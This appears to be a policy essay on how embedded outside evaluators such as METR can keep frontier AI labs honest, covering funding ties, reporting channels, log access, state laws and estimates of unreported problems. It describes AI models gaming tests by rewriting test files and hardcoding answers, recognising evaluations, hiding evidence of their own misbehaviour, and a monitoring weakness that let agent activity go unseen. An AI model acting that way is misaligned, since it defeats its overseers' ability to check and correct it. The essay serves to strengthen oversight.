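Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges gives several reasons why the comparison fails.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding includes $10 million that came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.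 The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't send its examiners home.

METR's defenders can point to its published criticism of Anthropic. In May it wrote that a risk report failed to support its own conclusion, and in November it wrote that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said it had not reached. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have written either. Anthropic responded to the May review by giving METR more access. The October terms, which came after Gyges's essay, also removed the company's veto over what METR publishes.

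The answer on money is weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used the free model access in the November assessment to analyse data, which looks more like a working expense than a fee. But METR's website says it also uses the access companies provide for its research and engineering, so losing it would affect more than one review. METR's recent fundraising should make it easier to do without free access, but would not address the concern about who is behind the donor of the RAND grant.

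Gyges is right that six people can't watch a company of thousands, but they can be useful without watching everything. In Gujarat, re-checking one reading in five, combined with other reforms, made auditors far more honest. The reviewers do have to know where to look. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

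METR's published disagreements are also limited evidence of its independence. In its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but agreed each time that the catastrophic risk under review was low. Anthropic could therefore tolerate the criticism without changing its plans. Nobody has yet seen what METR would write, or what Anthropic would do about METR's access, if METR concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release. Social ties and the fear of losing access would matter most in that case.

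If Anthropic ended METR's access after such a finding, the change would be easy to notice, because Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly. Letting an agreement lapse a year later, or declining a few more requests for data, would attract much less attention.

If the evidence were public, other researchers could judge it for themselves, and it would matter less whom METR's staff knew at Anthropic. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay published nine days after Gyges's, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies don't make standard, checkable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. An accountant with no friends at Anthropic would still have to make a judgment call. The November redactions made less of the evidence public, so they make Gyges's objections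 harder to set aside.

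## How an AI lab can keep its staff candid and its reviewers independent

METR learned a lot at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic could decide how much of it became public. Most choices in designing a safety review involve a similar tradeoff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers many of these tradeoffs for outside reviewers who work inside a lab. AI labs had hosted only two short pilots of such reviews when the paper was written, so the drawbacks it lists are mostly predictions.

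### Reviewing early and repeatedly

Early review makes it easier for developers to disclose problems, because a delay matters less when the release date is far away. It can also catch problems that a late review can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also have learned to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning evaluation in 2% of cases to over 20% during one stretch of training.

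Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs. It would have been useful, for example, to ask OpenAI how it responded when its staff noticed the message board in May.

Charnock and colleagues point out that if a lab chooses when reviews happen, it may invite reviewers when it expects good news, and that a fixed schedule gives it time to tidy up its documents. A lab could agree to call reviewers in after certain events, such as a failed safeguard, but the reviewers would then depend on the lab to tell them about the event. Surprise visits avoid these problems but are hard to combine with security checks. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer reviewers who stay permanently. This takes more staff, and long contact can make the reviewers too sympathetic to the lab.

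Early review helps only if early problems have mild consequences for the team. If a board counts every oddity in a partly trained model against the team, engineers will learn to keep quiet about problems sooner.

### Separating the person who hears a report from the person who decides

American pilots report safety problems to NASA, which can't punish them, instead of to their regulator. A lab could set up a small office that takes engineers' reports, removes their names and passes the problems to the board. The office would have no say over releases, and the board would not know which engineer to blame.

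Someone in the office might soften the engineer's wording, so the office should pass on the original count and the run records. The board also can't question the engineer directly, and in a small team, removing her name will do little to hide her identity.

Outside reviewers also need a way to reach the company's leaders. Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and that serious or unresolved ones go on to the board of directors. Their example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases. This gets findings quickly to someone with power, but the same person then receives the bad news and decides what to do about it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. This would make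 it harder for one executive to hold back a finding, but it would also mean more work for directors, who may not understand the details.

### Giving reviewers their own access to logs

A reviewer who can read the logs doesn't need the engineer to volunteer the six runs. She can also find problems that no employee knows about. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, it found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

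The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for reviewers to have the same access as a lab's highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' data. Charnock and colleagues say a lab should grant every relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the reviewer. The drawback is that more people see valuable secrets.

Staff may censor themselves if reviewers can read their messages. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving reviewers access to internal messaging channels, but warn that employees might move sensitive conversations to places reviewers can't see. The lab's own managers might then lose sight of those conversations too. Logs of what a model did carry less of this risk because software writes them automatically. A sensible compromise may be to open all records of model behaviour to reviewers but require a specific reason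 for reading staff messages. But reviewers could then find that a model had cheated without learning who had known about it.

METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that labs should protect their logging tools as carefully as they protect other critical security systems.

### Asking specific questions

An engineer who thinks six bad runs in 300 are noise can honestly answer "no" when a reviewer asks if she has any concerns. It is much harder for her to honestly leave those runs out if the reviewer asks in how many runs the model changed a test file.

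Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds a whole review on specific statements, with the developer making safety claims that outsiders try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developer aligns and controls it:

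1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The company would detect any reasoning about it.

Some of these claims are easier to disprove than others. One log entry could refute the third, but people could argue indefinitely about whether the tests behind the second were strong enough. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas, so its reports should give some idea of how well the approach works.

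Cotra considers companies' current claims too vague to verify. She also warns that a model may score well on a test of its intentions only because training taught it to do well on the test. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and gather evidence, as scientists do. Auditors could begin later, once researchers agree on what counts as adequate safety.

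Apollo could reply that companies will learn to make precise claims by being asked for them. Cotra's objection is strongest for problems that nobody has thought of, since nobody will have written a claim about them. A lab could accommodate both views by having its staff attest to a fixed list of claims at every review and leaving reviewers some time for their own questions.

Attestations also have drawbacks. Lawyers will want cautious wording, and people can sign false statements in good faith. Anthropic apparently made an honest mistake of this kind when it first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on a model's reasoning. Signers should therefore explain how they checked each answer.

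### Protecting people who report and requiring them to do so

Denmark got more reports from air traffic controllers after it promised them immunity and made reporting compulsory. A lab could adopt a similar rule. An engineer who sees a model tamper with its own tests would have three days to report it, and the lab would not count the report against her in deciding her pay or promotion. Knowingly failing to report would be misconduct.

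A short deadline for reporting problems would leave staff little time to fix them secretly. A duty to report would also make an employee seem less disloyal, since colleagues can't easily resent her for following the rules. However, the lab would have many trivial reports to read. It would also have to stop tying bonuses to release dates, which some managers see as a useful way to keep projects on time.

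Staff also need to know what they may tell outsiders. OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed still disagree about whether its rules on this were clear. A lab could list a few forbidden subjects and allow everything else. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, which presumably means without a manager or lawyer in the room. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that employees will reveal confidential information or mention worries they haven't raised with management. Hearing those worries is mostly a benefit for a lab that wants to know about hidden problems.

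Reviewers need protection as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lab promise in the contract not to sue reviewers for good-faith work within the agreed limits. This promise is hard to word because the most important finding may lie just outside those limits.

### Paying and appointing reviewers

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them, although the reform also included re-checks. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a similar separation, in which AI companies would pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Having the Forum start it would probably raise money fastest, but reviewers would be independent only if someone other than the companies decided who got the money.

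Under the minimum conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, AI companies must not own or govern the reviewing organisation, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings. The reviewers should also have funding that continues if a company dislikes their conclusions. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A large consultancy, which sells many services, could find it harder than a small nonprofit to meet the condition about other business.

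Reviewers can have personal and professional ties to labs as well as financial ones. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating reviewers between labs and making them wait before taking a job at one, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors sometimes must, but they put more weight on disclosing conflicts of interest. Few people have the necessary skills, and excluding everyone with a connection to a lab would leave hardly anyone.

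Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, according to Curi. Such reviewers would not be too friendly with the lab they were reviewing, but they would see a competitor's secrets.

These proposals focus more on how reviewers are funded than on how easily a lab can dismiss them. A lab could sign a two-year agreement with a reviewer that it can end early only if an outside arbitrator finds a breach of security. The lab might then be stuck with an incompetent reviewer for two years. Hosting several review organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends, reduces that risk and makes it more noticeable when a lab drops one.

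### Limiting redactions

The published proposals agree that a lab should not be able to remove a finding because it is embarrassing, but they differ on how much else it may remove. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows temporary redactions to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The exception for intellectual property is large, and Anthropic could have used it to justify much of what it removed from METR's November assessment.

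Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, and want the reviewers to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a lab block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had happened. This might persuade a nervous lab to take part. Readers would reasonably suspect the worst of a lab that used the clause, but they wouldn't know whether it was hiding a dangerous model or only an embarrassing email.

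In October, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. METR already insists on the right to say whether redactions affect its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Reviewers can use these rights to tell readers how much is missing, but the rights don't let anyone check the conclusions.

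For that reason, Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She gives three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that leave out the practical details. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could join the debate over standards. And everyone could see which reviewers are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

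Publishing everything would also help attackers and could speed up rival labs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more limited sharing instead of full publication. Governments would receive the most commercially sensitive details, while information about risks, including near misses, would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own. A lab that hid its problems would then lose access to the other developers' information. Cotra is sceptical of private sharing between labs, which she says people have tried and found very difficult.

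The AI Evaluator Forum offers its AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn conditions like these into agreed terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. But all these proposals depend on a lab agreeing to them. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts are "only based on their goodwill".

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.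 A coding model that rewrites tests in 2% of runs almost certainly doesn't meet this definition. Developers must also send the state, by default every three months, summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors if they reasonably believe that the developer is breaking this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer who trains coding models might not be covered, and her six runs would hardly pose such a danger. METR's staff are not the lab's employees, so they have to rely on other laws or their contract for protection.

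New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so it adds very little to the penalty *P* for concealment in the small model of disclosure.

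Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits, every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Charnock and colleagues quote the law, SB 315, as requiring a large developer to "retain a third party" to check that it complies with the law. On its face, that wording lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

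In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. The code asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate those models. It also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act.

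Much of the benefit of whistleblower laws, perhaps most of it, may come from concerns that employees raise inside their companies. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI 16* cites a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people for tips about financial misconduct. About 75% of those who received an award in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concern internally. The figure covers only people who went on to tell the regulator, so it doesn't measure how many others told no one. But it suggests that a lab usually has a chance to hear a complaint before the government does.

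These laws could also discourage labs from looking for problems or writing them down. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, and Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing incident reports and board minutes with reviewers may make them easier to demand this way. That could make a lab reluctant to share them. A cautious lawyer might even advise the engineer to mention the six runs by telephone to avoid creating a written record.

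Lawmakers could reduce this effect by penalising a lab for skipping an agreed test, whatever the test would have shown, and by limiting how others can use what it reports voluntarily. A lab can help by having its software record every run, so that no one has to choose whether to create the evidence. SB 53 is less than a year old and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so it is too early to know whether they will weaken or strengthen the effect.

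### Estimating how much goes unreported

A lab that changes its reviews can estimate whether staff have become more candid by comparing two independent lists of problems. It can't tell from the number of reports alone.

Suppose staff report 40 problems. Reviewers who haven't seen those reports search the logs and find 20, of which 8 are also on the staff's list. Staff had therefore reported 8 of the reviewers' 20 problems, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all problems, their 40 reports are 40% of the total:

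40 × 20 / 8 = 100

By this estimate, staff left about 60 problems unreported. The reviewers found 12 of these, leaving roughly 48 on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The method works only if reviewers can find the problems staff leave out as easily as the ones they report. Deliberate hiding makes the omitted problems harder to find, so the better staff are at hiding them, the lower and more reassuring the estimate. A lab might have 200 problems, of which staff treat 100 openly and hide 100. Staff report 50 of the open ones. Reviewers find 30 of the open problems, including 15 that staff reported, but only 5 of the hidden ones, because someone kept them out of the logs. The estimate is then 50 × 35 / 15, or about 117. If the hidden problems had been as easy to find as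 the open ones, reviewers would have found 60 in all, and the estimate would have been the correct 200.

The estimate can also be too high if reviewers avoid subjects they know staff have covered, or fail to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same problem. Small numbers also make it unreliable. If, by chance, 5 problems had appeared on both lists instead of 8, the estimate would have been 160, and with 11 it would have been 73.

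The trend may therefore be more useful than the total. A lab could track the share of the reviewers' findings that staff had already reported, which is 40% here, and see whether it changes when a board gains or loses a veto. That would be better evidence on the engineer's question than most evidence from other industries. The measure would stop working if managers rewarded teams for a high share, because staff would concentrate on reporting whatever reviewers were sure to find.

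A lab could also have a few trusted people plant ten known cases of cheating in the records of a test model, then count how many of these cases staff notice, write down and pass on. This would show at which step problems go missing. Staff may resent the practice, so the lab should announce it in advance and never use the results to judge individuals.

### One finding under three designs

Return to the engineer whose model rewrote the tests in 6 of 300 runs, three weeks before its release. As before, she would lose 5 from a delay, 10 from blame and another 50 if someone discovered that she had hidden the problem. The chances in this table are invented:

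| | Late outside veto | In-house embedded team | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that telling delays the release | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Blame for telling | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected loss from telling | 13 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Chance that the problem surfaces anyway | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss from silence | 9.75 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

In the first design, an outside panel that can block the release meets in ten days and sees only slides and written answers. The engineer has more to lose by telling the panel about the problem than by keeping quiet, so she spends the ten days on a fix. The model stops rewriting tests, but she doesn't check whether it has found another way to cheat. The panel reads "minor known issues" and approves the release. A more public-spirited engineer would have told the panel. But its members have no stake in the release date and couldn't judge how serious the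 problem was, so they might have blocked the model for months.

In the second, the lab employs a safety team that sits with the engineers and reads their logs. She tells a member of the team the same afternoon. Together they find that the model has permission to edit the folder containing the tests, and they fix it within two days. The head of the safety team reports to the executive who promised the release date, and his summary lists the problem as resolved. He may well be right, but nobody without a stake in the release has repeated the test, and the people who approve the release never see the 2% figure.

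The combined design has outsiders who have worked in the lab since training began, a separate reports office, and a board that can block a release or attach conditions to it:

1. The engineer reports the six runs within three days, as the rules require. The reports office passes on the records without her name.
2. The outside team repeats the test with 3,000 runs and counts 58 cases, or 1.9%. It also finds 20 runs in which the model wrote the expected answers directly into the program instead of repairing it.
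3. The team asks the head of the project to attest that nobody had seen either behaviour before. He searches the records before he signs, and finds a note from two months earlier that describes the second one.
4. The board reads the counts and the note. It delays the release by a week so that the engineers can remove the model's access to the tests and retrain it against the second kind of cheating. It also requires a new check after 30 days of use.
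5. The outside team publishes the counts and the conditions, and says what the lab removed from its report.

This design is the most expensive, because the lab pays for the reports office, the desks and the extra runs. The lab also has to show outsiders its training methods, and it releases the model a week late even though the model might have done no harm. The engineer's colleagues may still guess that she reported the problem. The whole sequence also depends on step 1. If the engineer had taken the six runs for noise, or had never run the 300 tests, the board would have heard about the cheating only if the outside team had thought to look for it.
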